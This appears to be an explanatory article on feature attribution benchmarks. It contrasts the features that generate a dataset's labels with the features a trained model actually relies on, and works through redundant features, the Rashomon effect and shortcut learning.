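# Data-Generating Ground Truth and Model-Reliance Ground Truth in Feature Attribution Benchmarks

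## What an attribution benchmark measures

Feature attribution methods explain a single output of a machine-learning model by giving each input feature a score, meant to measure how much that feature contributed to the output. A hospital might want such scores for a scan that a model has flagged as cancerous. Attribution methods often disagree, so researchers compare them on benchmarks. In a common kind of benchmark, researchers construct the data themselves, so they know which features determine the right answers. They count an attribution as correct when its high scores fall on those features. But an attribution describes the model, not the data, and a model can reach the right answers using other features.

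### Models and attributions

A model here is a function that takes a list of features (a patient's measurements, the pixels of an image, a sensor's readings over time) and returns an output, often a class such as "diabetic" or a probability for each class. The label is the answer that the dataset gives for each example. Training adjusts the numbers inside the function so that its outputs match the labels on the training examples. Training accuracy is the share of those examples that the model classifies correctly, and test accuracy is the same share on separate examples not used in training. Test accuracy is more informative because a flexible model can memorise its training set. Since both figures only compare outputs with labels, they don't show which features the function depends on.

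*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) defines a local attribution as a list of numbers, each estimating one feature's importance for one prediction. Gradient methods measure how fast the output changes when a feature changes by a tiny amount; *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) drew the result over an image as a heat map, or saliency map. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced Integrated Gradients, which adds up the gradients along a straight path from a neutral baseline, such as a black image, to the actual input. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) brought Shapley-based methods together under the name SHAP. These methods add the features one at a time, note how much each addition changes the expected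 prediction, and average each feature's changes over every possible order.

These are different quantities, and they can give conflicting results on a single case. Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, applied four methods to a neural network's prediction of diabetes for one patient. SHAP and Integrated Gradients agreed that the patient's glucose level pushed the prediction towards "diabetic", but they gave body-mass index opposite signs. Both methods may have calculated correctly. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) write in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that each method describes some mathematical property of the model, and that calling this property "importance" needs a justification. *Null importance* (2026) sorts the senses of "importance" into statistical, predictive, functional and causal ones.

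### Why researchers plant the answer

Settling such a disagreement requires a known correct answer, and nobody has one for ordinary data. As Yang and Kim (2019) point out in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, we do not know which features are important to a model.

In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a network learns to detect cancer from X-rays that come from a general hospital and a specialised cancer centre, and the cancer centre prints a small timestamp in the corner of its images. Most cancer cases come from the centre, so the timestamp predicts cancer, and the network may rely on it. If an attribution method highlights that corner, the network may be using the timestamp or the method may be wrong, and looking at the picture won't settle which. One could at least test the timestamp's effect by running the network on the same image with and without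 it. But people use attribution methods to find artefacts they have not thought of, and they can't set up such a test for those in advance.

Other ways of checking attributions also have problems. One is to draw a box around the object in a photograph and measure how much of the attribution falls inside it, but Sundararajan and colleagues mention a butterfly whose leaf may also have contributed to the classification. Another is to delete the highest-scoring features and measure how much the output falls. Yang and Kim point out that an image with pieces missing may be unlike anything in the training set, so the output may fall because the image is unusual. Retraining the model on the altered images avoids this problem but tests a different model. Sundararajan and colleagues concluded that no empirical test they could think of would separate artefacts of altering the data from faults in the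 model or the attribution method, so they turned to axioms instead.

Many others turned to planted data, where the researchers build in the answer themselves. A survey page from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, lists the usual methods. Some researchers compose images from simple shapes and compute the label from the shapes. Others insert a trigger that changes the prediction, or tile several pictures into a mosaic where only one tile matters. For tables of numbers, researchers commonly draw the features at random and compute the label from a formula.

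### The usual procedure

Most of these benchmarks follow the same steps. A recent and fairly typical one comes from *AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026), which tests a new gradient-based method against four established ones. The simplest of the benchmark's three tasks works as follows.

1. Choose the features that will decide the label, the generating features. Katakam's examples have twenty features, and only five of them affect the label.
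2. Generate the data. For each of 5,000 examples, Katakam computes three weighted sums of the five features, one per class, adds a little random noise, and takes the class with the largest sum as the label. The other fifteen features are pure noise.
3. Train a model to high accuracy. A neural network trained on four-fifths of the examples classified 92.1 per cent of the remainder correctly.
4. Run the attribution methods on the trained model. All five methods explain the same saved network.
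5. Compare the scores with the answer key.

The simplest key is a ground-truth mask, which is the list of features, or the region of an image, that the benchmark counts as correct. Katakam also computes a graded key from the formula behind the labels. The software package in Baer's *xaitimesynth* (2026) produces masks automatically for time series. It adds a short pattern that differs between the classes to a background signal, then marks the pattern's position with ones and all other positions with zeros.

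Steps one and two fix what decides the label, and step five treats this as what the model uses. Whether the model does use it depends on step three. Baer spells out the assumption that if the planted pattern is the only information in the data that separates the classes, and the model is highly accurate, then the model probably relies on the pattern. This is reasonable, but Baer notes that it can fail if the generating process leaves an unintended difference between the classes, such as in the overall statistics of the signal, and the model picks up on that.

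Even without such leaks, the assumption can be too coarse. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places circles, squares and triangles on busy backgrounds. Because the backgrounds carry no information about the class, it argues that any attribution to them must be an error. For an accurate model this seems right, or nearly right, but it doesn't establish which part of the shape the model uses. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) ask how anyone would know whether a network recognises a square by the whole square, by its straight edges or only by its corners, and they stress that training doesn't guarantee any of these.

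On Katakam's harder task, which uses a nonlinear formula, the best method put 24 per cent of its total score on the noise features and SHAP put 41 per cent there. Katakam counts all of this against the methods. But the network had reached 100 per cent accuracy on training labels that contained random noise, and only 85 per cent on the test set. To fit the labels that the noise had changed, the network had to use something besides the formula, and the noise features are an obvious candidate. So some of SHAP's 41 per cent could accurately describe the network. Katakam accepts this for the test examples that the network got wrong and excludes them from the scoring for that reason, but the network could also have used the noise features on examples it got right.

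### Precision, recall and AUROC

The comparison in step five needs a number. Take five features, *a* to *e*, and a mask that contains *a* and *b*. A method returns these scores:

| Feature | In the mask? | Attribution score |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | yes | 0.45 |
| *b* | yes | 0.15 |
| *c* | no | 0.25 |
| *d* | no | 0.10 |
| *e* | no | 0.05 |

Precision and recall require a cut-off that determines which features count as selected. Precision is the share of the selected features that are in the mask. Recall is the share of the mask's features that the method selected. Selecting the top two features, *a* and *c*, gives a precision and recall of 1/2. Selecting the top three, *a*, *c* and *b*, raises precision to 2/3 and recall to 1. Selecting all five would also give a recall of 1, but a precision of only 2/5, so recall is of little use on its own.

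Scores can also be summed without a cut-off. Zhang and colleagues use a soft version of precision, the score inside the mask divided by the total score (ignoring signs), which here is 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60. Zhou and colleagues call this the attribution percentage, and it appears in Baer's package as relevance mass accuracy. Katakam reports the remainder, here 0.40, as noise feature mass.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, covers every cut-off from the highest score to the lowest. The curve plots the true-positive rate, which is the share of the mask's features above the cut-off, against the false-positive rate, which is the share of the other features above it. The area is easier to compute as the probability that a randomly chosen feature from the mask has a higher score than a randomly chosen feature outside it. The table contains six such pairs. Feature *a*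 scores higher than *c*, *d* and *e*, while *b* scores higher than *d* and *e* but lower than *c*, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect ranking gives 1, a random one gives 0.5 on average, and a ranking with every mask feature at the bottom gives 0.

Different measures can rank the same methods differently. On Katakam's simplest task, LIME, a method that fits a small linear model to the network's outputs around one example, had the highest precision among the top features, 0.915 against 0.895 for Katakam's own method. Yet LIME put 17 per cent of its score on noise features, while Katakam's method put only 7 per cent there. All the measures take the mask as given, so switching between them can't correct errors in it.

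### Faithfulness and plausibility

The scoring relies on a distinction between plausible and faithful explanations, which Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) drew in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* and which is now used well beyond language processing. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. A faithful attribution therefore correctly reports what the model's output depends on, whether or not those features produced the labels. In the X-ray example, a heat map over the tumour looks plausible, but it is unfaithful if the network uses the timestamp.

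An explanation's usefulness to people also doesn't prove that it is faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical explanation system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system than without it, because they could distrust predictions that came with highlighted punctuation. Yet the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model works.

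*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) notes that researchers often measure plausibility by how closely a model's highlights match those of human annotators. This match is easily mistaken for evidence of faithfulness. Rawal and colleagues object that image benchmarks often reward an explanation for selecting the "correct" region whether or not the model used it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness tests should not involve human judgement at all, because a person who could judge whether an explanation is faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Researchers have not settled on an alternative. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), they still have to rely on proxies for faithfulness, and the results can vary with the task and the model.

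In planted data, the mask comes from a formula rather than from anyone's opinion. DFKI accordingly classifies comparisons with human annotations as tests of plausibility and comparisons with synthetic ground truth as tests of fidelity, or faithfulness. However, it requires that the data admit exactly one valid rationale, and adds that real benchmarks do not always meet this condition. When the data admit several, the mask records the one the benchmark's designer had in mind. That is an expectation about the model, much like an annotator's, so Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to human expectations seems to apply to it as well.

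### Two identical features

A very small example makes the difficulty exact. Each input has five features. The first, x1, is 0 or 1 at random, and the label equals x1. The second, x2, is an exact copy of x1. The remaining three, x3 to x5, are random noise. The author of the benchmark computed the labels from x1, so the mask contains only x1. (Ordinary tables hold near relatives of this case, such as a temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit.)

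Suppose a model trained on these data learns to return x2 and ignore every other feature. Given the input (1, 1, 0, 1, 0), whose label is 1, it returns 1. Because x1 and x2 never differ in the data, the model is right on every training and test example, and would be right on any new example from the same source. Its accuracy therefore doesn't reveal that it ignores x1. Changing x2 alone would flip the output, but changing x1 alone would not.

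An attribution method that describes this model correctly must give all the credit to x2, which is not in the mask. Is that attribution wrong?

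## The features behind the labels and the features a model uses

The attribution's score depends on the choice of ground truth. x1 determines the labels, but the model uses x2, so an attribution to x2 gets zero against the data-generating ground truth and a perfect score against the model-reliance ground truth.

### Two answer keys

The data-generating ground truth marks the features the benchmark's author used to compute or plant the labels. The model-reliance ground truth marks the features on which the trained model's output depends. Retraining the model on the same data can change the model-reliance ground truth but not the data-generating one.

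Miró-Nicolau and colleagues draw the same distinction and define the right answer as the features that influence the model's prediction, even when the model relies on a spurious correlation. They measure the importance of one part of an input as the model's output on the whole input minus its output with that part removed. The word "reliance" follows Fisher, Rudin and Dominici's *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018), which separates one model's reliance on a feature from the range of reliance across all models that perform well.

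Both kinds of ground truth correspond to sensible questions. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, argue that analysts often want to learn about the process behind the data, and study a model only as a surrogate for it. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, say the choice depends on the application, and give one example from credit risk and one from biology. A biologist looking for the genes behind a disease may not care about the model at all, but a lender explaining a refusal needs to know what the lending model used. Attribution benchmarks are meant for questions like the lender's, about what a model used.

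### Five ways for a feature to be irrelevant

"Depends on" is still imprecise and can be read in more than two ways. *Null importance*, by Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, makes it precise by giving five main definitions of when a feature does not matter.

| Kind of irrelevance | Feature j is irrelevant when | What the definition describes |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | the function's output never changes with x_j, whatever values the other features have | a function, such as a trained model |
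| Marginal statistical | x_j on its own carries no information about the label | the data |
| Conditional statistical | x_j carries no further information about the label for someone who has all the other features | the data |
| Risk-based | the best model of a chosen kind has the same average error without x_j | the data, together with a kind of model and a measure of error |
| Causal | setting x_j to another value leaves the distribution of the label unchanged | the process that produces the data |

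Only functional irrelevance can describe a particular trained model. A feature is functionally irrelevant if the other features alone determine the function's output for every possible input, including inputs that never occur in the data. Marginal and conditional irrelevance do not depend on any trained model. Risk-based irrelevance concerns the best achievable model in a class, such as all linear models, rather than the model someone has trained.

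Ewald and colleagues illustrate the two statistical definitions with a doctor studying several biomarkers and a disease. The doctor could ask which biomarkers are associated with the disease, which is a marginal question, or whether a certain measurement is necessary when the others are available, which is a conditional one. They add that no single importance score can give insight into both.

The example with the copied feature gives a different list under almost every definition. Both x1 and x2 are marginally relevant, since either one predicts the label perfectly. Neither is relevant in the conditional or risk-based sense, because each adds no information once the other is known. Only x1 is causally relevant, because overwriting x2 after the copying would not change any label. Only x2 is functionally relevant for the model m, which returns x2. The benchmark's mask matches the causal list,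 the model-reliance ground truth matches the functional list for m, and the statistical lists match neither.

### Where the definitions come apart

A feature can be marginally irrelevant but conditionally relevant, as exclusive or (XOR) shows. If the label is 1 when two independent fair coin flips differ and 0 when they match, each coin is marginally irrelevant because it leaves the label at fifty-fifty on its own, but conditionally relevant because the two coins together determine the label. (Raskutti and colleagues use XOR elsewhere in their paper, but their numbered example of this case does not work. Its label equals X1, so X2 adds nothing once X1 is known.) A feature can also be marginally relevant but conditionally irrelevant. In an example from Ewald and colleagues, the label equals X1 and X2 is X1 plus a little noise, so X2 predicts the label well on its own but adds nothing once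 X1 is known.

The most important case for benchmarks is Y = (X1 + X2)/2, where X1 and X2 are always equal. Either feature alone determines Y, so each is conditionally irrelevant given the other. Yet the function (x1 + x2)/2 depends on both inputs. For example, it gives 0 at (0, 0) and 1 at (2, 0), although the data never contain the second point. The functions x1, x2 and (x1 + x2)/2 use different features but return the same value on every example that can occur.

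Risk-based irrelevance also depends on the kind of model. Let X1 be uniform between −1 and 1, let X2 be its square, and let the label equal X2. X2 is conditionally irrelevant because it can be computed from X1. A model flexible enough to square X1 therefore loses nothing without X2. A linear model predicts perfectly with X2, but without it the best it can do is predict 1/3 every time, with a mean squared error of 4/45, or about 0.09.

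A feature can be causally relevant even if it doesn't improve prediction. If X determines M and M determines the label, X adds no information about the label once M is known, but changing X still changes the label. The reverse happens when the features are noisy readings of unmeasured quantities that drive the label. The readings predict the label well, but changing them doesn't affect it.

A trained model can depend on features that have no connection with the label. Ewald and colleagues construct a model that returns x1 − x2, where X1 and X2 are equal and independent of the label, so it returns 0 until the features are shuffled. Shuffling X1 alone raises the model's mean squared error from 1 to 3, so a method that shuffles features would correctly report X1 as important to this model. *xplainfi* (2026), which presents a software package for such methods, explains more generally that importance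 scores based on prediction error measure reliance under a particular way of disturbing the data, which is not equivalent to statistical dependence.

### The argument that benchmarks rely on

Benchmarks that score attributions against the generating features need some reason to expect the two keys to match. Their authors seldom write it out in full, but it comes to this:

1. The labels depend only on the generating features.
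2. The trained model predicts the labels accurately.
3. An accurate model uses the generating features and no others.
4. A faithful attribution reports the features that the model uses.

It follows that a faithful attribution highlights the generating features and nothing else. The DFKI survey page describes the inference that a model with accurate predictions uses the intended rationale as the "central assumption" of such comparisons. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* grants that a network trained on ordinary photographs may rely on unexpected shortcuts, but considers it reasonable to assume that a network trained on its synthetic shapes relies on the regions marked by the mask.

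The benchmark's author can make the labels depend only on the generating features, and careful construction can mostly prevent leaks and label noise from spoiling this. The labels then depend causally on only those features, because the author's program reads nothing else. Statistically, however, the labels in the copied-feature example depend on x2 exactly as much as on x1. Training gives the model only the features and labels, not the program, so the model can respond only to statistical dependence. The labels can therefore depend causally on only the generating features without restricting the model to those features.

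A benchmark's author can measure a model's accuracy, but nobody has set how much is enough. *OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022), a widely used benchmark for tables of numbers, reports accuracies on its synthetic data of 90.32 per cent for a neural network and 81.76 per cent for logistic regression, a simple linear classifier. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarises pitfalls that Faber and colleagues identified for graph neural networks, which classify networks of linked points. One is that an attribution method may miss the planted pattern because a poorly performing model never learned it. High accuracy is not required if the ground truth comes from the model itself. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, for example, score attributions for a time-series classifier with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of only 0.63.

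A faithful attribution reports what the model uses, almost by definition, but "uses" must be tied to a range of inputs. Raskutti and colleagues distinguish a function that ignores a feature everywhere, one that ignores it in some neighbourhood of the input, and one whose slope in that feature is zero at the input itself. For smooth functions, each condition implies the next, but the converses do not hold. They computed saliency maps for ten handwritten zeros, five that a small image network classified with most confidence and five with least. The maps for the confident predictions were almost blank because the output had saturated and tiny changes no longer moved it, although the network must still have used the pixels to make those predictions. Benchmark designers should state which range they mean, but no choice of range implies anything about where the labels came from.

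The remaining premise is that an accurate model uses the generating features and no others. The argument depends on it because it is the only premise that connects the inputs of f with the inputs of m. But an accurate model can leave out some generating features or use features that did not generate the labels.

A model may use features other than the ones that determine the labels. Agarwal and colleagues give a case with four features, A to D, where the labels depend only on A and B. If C and D are correlated with A and B, a model can base its predictions on C and D and still be very accurate. An attribution method that correctly reports C and D then looks wrong when it is scored against A and B.

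A model may also ignore features that helped generate the data. Zhang and colleagues made images whose designed features were objects in the centre and objects at the edge. They trained a network to 100 per cent training accuracy, and their tests showed that it ignored the objects in the centre. The pitfalls for graph networks include a subtler version of this problem. A model that has to distinguish pattern A from pattern B can output "A" by default and detect only B. It then uses nothing in the mask of a graph that contains A, so an attribution has nothing there to identify. Ewald and colleagues show that ignoring a feature can even be optimal. If one feature sets the average of the response and another sets only its spread, the best model under squared error ignores the second, although both helped generate the data.

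*The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) finds that importance scores taken from a labelling formula disagree with the decision surface of an ordinary neural network trained on the formula's labels. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) reports a series of models trained on data with known importances. All had low error, but their SHAP values differed, and sometimes the order of the features did too. SHAP could be responsible for some of that variation, so this is weaker evidence about the models than Zhang and colleagues' direct test. For graph networks, *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) concludes that scoring explanations against the dataset's ground truth is incorrect whenever the model does not rely on it.

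Agarwal and colleagues try to guarantee the premise through the design of their data. Their generator draws points in well-separated clusters, makes the features independent within each cluster, and randomly picks the features that decide the label there. They conclude that any accurate model trained on these data will rely on the features in the answer key. Independence helps a good deal, since no C can stand in for A, but the conclusion holds only for a model at, or extremely near, the best possible accuracy. A model could follow the labelling rule exactly, except that it gives the opposite answer whenever one of the noise features is in the top 5 per cent of its values. Where the rule fits the labels perfectly, this model is right 95 per cent of the time, compared with 90.32 per cent for their own network, yet its output depends on a feature outside the key. A model also has to identify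 a point's cluster before it can apply that cluster's rule, and the features that separate the clusters need not be in the key.

The premise can still hold in some benchmarks, but it is an empirical claim about a particular network, so someone has to check it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a procedure by Bastings and colleagues for text classifiers that includes this check. They plant a word as a shortcut, verify that the trained model uses it, and only then test whether attribution methods rank it near the top.

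### When the two keys must agree

Raskutti and colleagues also prove some results in the other direction. Random assignment of a feature's values, for example, makes marginal and causal irrelevance coincide, and a sufficiently rich class of models with a suitable measure of error does the same for risk-based and conditional irrelevance. The result that bears on benchmarks is their Lemma 1, which connects a function with the data. It makes four assumptions about a response Y, a function f and a feature x_j:

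- Determinism: Y = f(X) exactly, with no noise.
- Regularity: with the other features fixed, f is absolutely continuous in x_j. This rules out jumps and means that the slopes of f add up to its total change.
- Rich support: given the other features, x_j has a probability density that is positive almost everywhere in its range.
- Non-redundancy: the other features do not pin x_j down to a single value.

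Under these assumptions, x_j is functionally irrelevant for f, except on a set of inputs with probability zero, if and only if x_j is conditionally irrelevant to Y.

If f ignores x_j, the other features determine Y, so x_j adds nothing. Conversely, suppose x_j adds nothing once the other features are known. Since Y is exactly f(X), f must be constant over the values x_j can take given the other features. Rich support means that these values cover the whole range of x_j, so f ignores x_j. The example (X1 + X2)/2 shows why the proof needs non-redundancy. Once X2 is known, X1 has only one possible value, so f cannot vary with X1 in the data, even though it would if X1 could change while X2 stayed fixed.

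Typical benchmarks do not quite satisfy the assumptions. Katakam's labels contain random noise, which breaks determinism. Class labels also jump between values, which breaks regularity as stated. The lack of regularity seems harmless. Raskutti and colleagues need regularity because their proof uses slopes to express functional irrelevance, but the same reasoning covers class labels if one asks instead whether f changes at all.

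A much larger gap remains even when every assumption holds. The lemma establishes which features the labelling function f uses, but the attribution method explains the model m. To apply the result to m, a benchmark would also have to show that m equals f across the input space, or at least that m depends on the same features.

High test accuracy is a much weaker condition than that. Katakam's test set has only 1,000 points in twenty dimensions. A correct class shows only that m put the point on the right side of a boundary. Most attribution methods use the model's probabilities or their slopes, which can differ greatly between two models that assign the same classes. The methods also evaluate m at inputs that the data may never contain, such as the points on Integrated Gradients' path from a black image to a photograph. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* includes a theorem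 that two functions can have nearly the same average error on the training distribution and still disagree in a region that it rarely reaches. A modest shift of the data towards that region then raises the error of only one of them.

### The same scores under different keys

Suppose that m does equal f. The definition of irrelevance can still decide the score, and Raskutti and colleagues ran a simulation that isolates this effect. They mostly gave the attribution methods the true function f in place of a trained model, so errors in learning f play little part. (Some of the methods can't work that way and fit models of their own.)

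The simulation has ten data-generating mechanisms, D1 to D10. Each has 18 features, of which six have a deliberate structure and twelve are independent noise. Each mechanism generated seven datasets at each of three sizes, from 50 to 5,000 examples. Each method's score is the share of total importance, ignoring signs, that falls on irrelevant features, so lower is better. This share was then recalculated from the same importance scores under different definitions of "irrelevant". In D1 to D3, all six structured features are relevant under every definition, so changing the definition does not affect the share. It changes the share a great deal in D5 and D8, which both have three pairs of closely correlated features, (x1, x2), (x3, x4) and (x5, x6).

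| | Average response | Irrelevance of x2, x4 and x6, as the authors list it |
|---|---|---|
| D5 | 3(x1 + x3 + x5) | irrelevant under every definition except marginal |
| D8 | 1.5(x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 + x5 + x6) | conditionally, causally and risk-irrelevant; marginally and functionally relevant |

In D5, the second member of each pair is a noisy proxy for the first and has no effect on the response. Ranking features by their correlation with the response gives the proxies high importance, which is correct under the marginal key and an error under the other four. The lasso, a linear regression that pushes small coefficients to zero, gave the proxies no importance. Knockoffs, a method that compares each feature with an artificial decoy, also moved them to zero, and did so more reliably as the sample grew. Correlation and knockoffs both work as intended here, but correlation measures marginal association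 and knockoffs test for conditional relevance, so each does well under the key that matches it.

D8 reverses the position of the methods that follow the function. Its response gives equal weight to both features in each pair. Integrated Gradients and permutation importance (the shuffling method) put high importance on x2, x4 and x6, as a faithful description of this function must. The formula implies that close to half of the importance from Integrated Gradients should fall on these three features. That half is correct under the functional key but counts as error under the conditional key, where the lasso did well because it set the same three features to zero. A benchmark could therefore rank either the lasso or Integrated Gradients higher on D8, depending on which definition its mask uses.

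For D8, the authors list x2, x4 and x6 as causally irrelevant. They define a feature as causally irrelevant if setting it to a different value leaves the distribution of the response unchanged. But the stated formula gives x2 a coefficient of 1.5, so setting x2 one unit higher raises the average response by 1.5. If the formula describes how the response arises, these features are causally relevant, and the importance that Integrated Gradients gives them should count in its favour under the causal key too.

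The conditional entry is only approximately right. In D8, x2 equals x1 plus a small amount of independent noise, and that noise enters the response with the same coefficient of 1.5. x2 therefore carries some information about the response beyond what x1 provides, which it would not if it were an exact copy of x1. When the noise is small, this extra information is hard to detect in a few hundred examples, which may be why x2 is treated as irrelevant. In D5, by contrast, the response contains x1 but not x2, so x2 adds nothing once x1 is known, however noisy x2 is.

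## Redundant features and the choice a model makes between them

Redundant features carry the same, or nearly the same, information about the label. The extreme case is x2, which is a copy of x1. The data give no reason to use one over the other, so which one the model uses depends on details of training.

### Every split between two copies is perfect

Suppose the features are numbers and y = x1 = x2. Any function f = a·x1 + (1 − a)·x2 then returns y on every example, because the weights add up to 1. With a = 1 the model is the labelling function, with a = 0 it doesn't use x1, and with a = −4 it computes 5·x2 − 4·x1. All of these models have zero error, so a can't be determined from accuracy, however much data one collects.

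Many training methods add a penalty on large weights, and the form of the penalty can determine a. Ridge regression penalises the sum of the squared weights, a² + (1 − a)², which is smallest at a = 1/2, so it divides the weight equally between x1 and x2. The lasso penalises |a| + |1 − a|, which equals 1 for every a between 0 and 1 and is larger outside that range. This rules out a = −4 but allows any value from 0 to 1, and which one the software returns depends on how it searches. A decision tree splits the data on one feature at a time, each time choosing the split that reduces the error most. Here splits on x1 and x2 reduce the error equally, so the program uses the feature that comes first in the table or picks one at random.

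If the mask contains only x1, a faithful attribution would put half its score inside the mask for the ridge model, anywhere from none to all of it for the lasso, and either none or all of it for a tree with a single split. The attribution method is equally good in all three cases.

### Units and noise

If x2 = 10·x1, as in a table that holds the same length in centimetres and in millimetres, and y is still x1, a linear model with weights w1 and w2 is perfect whenever w1 + 10·w2 = 1. The solution with the smallest sum of squares is w1 = 1/101 and w2 = 10/101. When x1 is 1, x2 is 10, so x1 contributes 1/101 to the output and x2, which did not generate the label, contributes 100/101, or about 99 per cent. The lasso now has a unique solution too. It puts all the weight on x2, because a weight of 1/10 on x2 gives the same output as a weight of 1 on x1 at a tenth of the penalty.

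The same thing happens without a penalty. Gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, changes each weight in proportion to the remaining error times the feature's value. Each step therefore changes w2 ten times as much as w1, and if both weights start at zero, they end at w1 = 1/101 and w2 = 10/101. Rescaling both columns to the same spread restores the equal split, but there is no such simple correction for the shape and colour of an object in a photograph.

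When the copy is noisy, the best predictor uses only x1, and the two answer keys match for that predictor. Let x2 = x1 + e, where e is noise independent of x1 and both have mean zero. The mean squared error is then (w1 + w2 − 1)² times the variance of x1, plus w2² times the variance of e. This is zero only when w1 = 1 and w2 = 0.

Using x1 instead of x2 may reduce the error very little, though. If the noise variance is 1 per cent of the variance of x1, a model that uses only x2 still explains about 99 per cent of the variance in the label. Even a mild ridge penalty gives x2 a nonzero weight. If the penalty adds λ times the squared weights to the mean squared error, and λ is small compared with the variance of x1, then w2 is about λ/(Var(e) + 2λ). This is close to 0 when λ is much smaller than the noise variance, 1/3 when the two are equal, and close to 1/2 when λ is much larger.

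### The Rashomon effect

In 2001, the statistician Leo Breiman named this multiplicity the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Zhang and colleagues use a version in which many models of the same kind can predict equally well from different information. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) defines the Rashomon set as all models whose loss, a measure of their error, is within a chosen tolerance of the best. If one feature is an exact copy of another, this set contains infinitely many models even when the tolerance is zero.

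An analyst could exploit this by choosing an explanation first and then a model that gives it. Someone who wanted to show that x1 doesn't matter could report the model with a = 0 and lose no accuracy. *Equally Good, Yet Different* (2026) calls this risk explanation hackability. It measures hackability by finding the feature that is among the *k* most important in the largest share of near-optimal models, then subtracting that share from 100 per cent. This measure is lenient because it is zero whenever one feature is in every model's top *k*, even if the rest of the top *k* differs completely from model to model.

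### Networks that ignore half of the mask

Zhang and colleagues trained the network that did not use the central objects on two images, one for each class. One image had a rectangle in the centre and a smaller rectangle at the top left edge. The other had a round object in the centre and another at the lower right edge. Both objects in each image counted as ground truth. After training, the network classified both images correctly. They then split each image into two, one with only the central object and one with only the edge object. The network's accuracy was 100 per cent on the edge objects alone and 50 per cent, or chance level, on the central objects alone.

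The test had only two images, so 50 per cent accuracy means that the network assigned both central objects to the same class. The central shape therefore did not decide the class, at least when it appeared alone. It may still have had some effect, because the network's probabilities could have changed without changing the class, and an image with an object missing is unlike the training images. Swapping the central objects between the two full images would have been a closer test. Still, the experiment establishes that a network can reach perfect accuracy while ignoring half of the mask, though it can't show how often this happens.

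Shah and colleagues (2020) found the same behaviour in a much larger experiment, which *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) recounts. Each image joined a handwritten digit to a photograph, with a 0 and a car in one class and a 1 and a truck in the other. Either half was enough to identify the class. The trained networks' predictions depended entirely on the digit, and substituting a different photograph did not change them. Larger networks, regularisation, adversarial training (training on deliberately altered inputs) and combining several networks made no difference. Networks can learn from the photographs, since the 2026 paper also reports a way to obtain ones that do. But a benchmark that planted the photographs as its signal would have scored a faithful attribution at zero for every network that Shah and colleagues trained.

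### What makes a network use one feature rather than another

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it). They generated data from two hidden quantities and embedded both in inputs of 100 numbers. Multiplying one quantity by a larger factor made it more available. They then compared each network's reliance on the more available quantity with that of the best possible classifier, on a scale where 0 means no excess reliance and 1 is the maximum.

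When each quantity alone predicted the class 90 per cent of the time, the networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they relied more on it even when it was less predictive, and one such network had an excess reliance of 0.53. Size had the same effect in images. ResNet-18, a standard image network, was trained on images of a circle and a square whose colours carried the two quantities, and it relied too heavily on the larger shape. Many attribution benchmarks also consist of simple shapes, so their sizes could affect which ones a network uses.

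Linear models showed little of this bias, probably because Hermann and colleagues gave each quantity its own noise. There is then a single best weighting, and a linear model can reach it whatever the scale of the inputs. In the example with the weights 1/101 and 10/101, one input was an exact copy of the other, so many weightings fit equally well and the scale of the inputs determined which one the model learned.

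*The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (2026) describes a related mechanism called gradient starvation, in which learning one predictive feature inhibits learning another. This can happen in the linear example because each change to a weight is proportional to the remaining error. Once one feature has removed most of the error, the weight on the other increases little.

A model's preference for one redundant feature over another can be nearly absolute. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) tested classifiers on images whose shape indicated one class and whose texture indicated another. With four classes and grey textures, accuracy by shape was 0.814 when texture had a precision of 0.25 as a cue, which is chance level, and 0.026 when texture was perfectly reliable. Shape was still a good cue when texture was perfectly reliable,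 but it had become redundant.

Different architectures can also share a preference. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) trained three very different kinds of network on data where several cues identified the class equally well, and found a consistent order of preference, with colour a strong cue. On photographs of faces, the three labelled cues (ethnicity, gender and age) could not fully account for the networks' perfect accuracy, so the networks had probably used an unlabelled cue as well. A benchmark designer's list of the redundant features in a dataset may also be incomplete.

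The amount of training data also affects which feature a model uses. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as a search for the shortest description of the labels. For N examples, the description takes L + N·c bits, where L is the number of bits needed to describe the model and c is the number of bits per example needed to correct its predictions. A more complex model gives the shorter description once N exceeds the increase in L divided by the decrease in c. For example, a model that takes 2,000 more bits to describe but 0.1 fewer bits per example to correct gives the shorter description once there are more than 20,000 examples.

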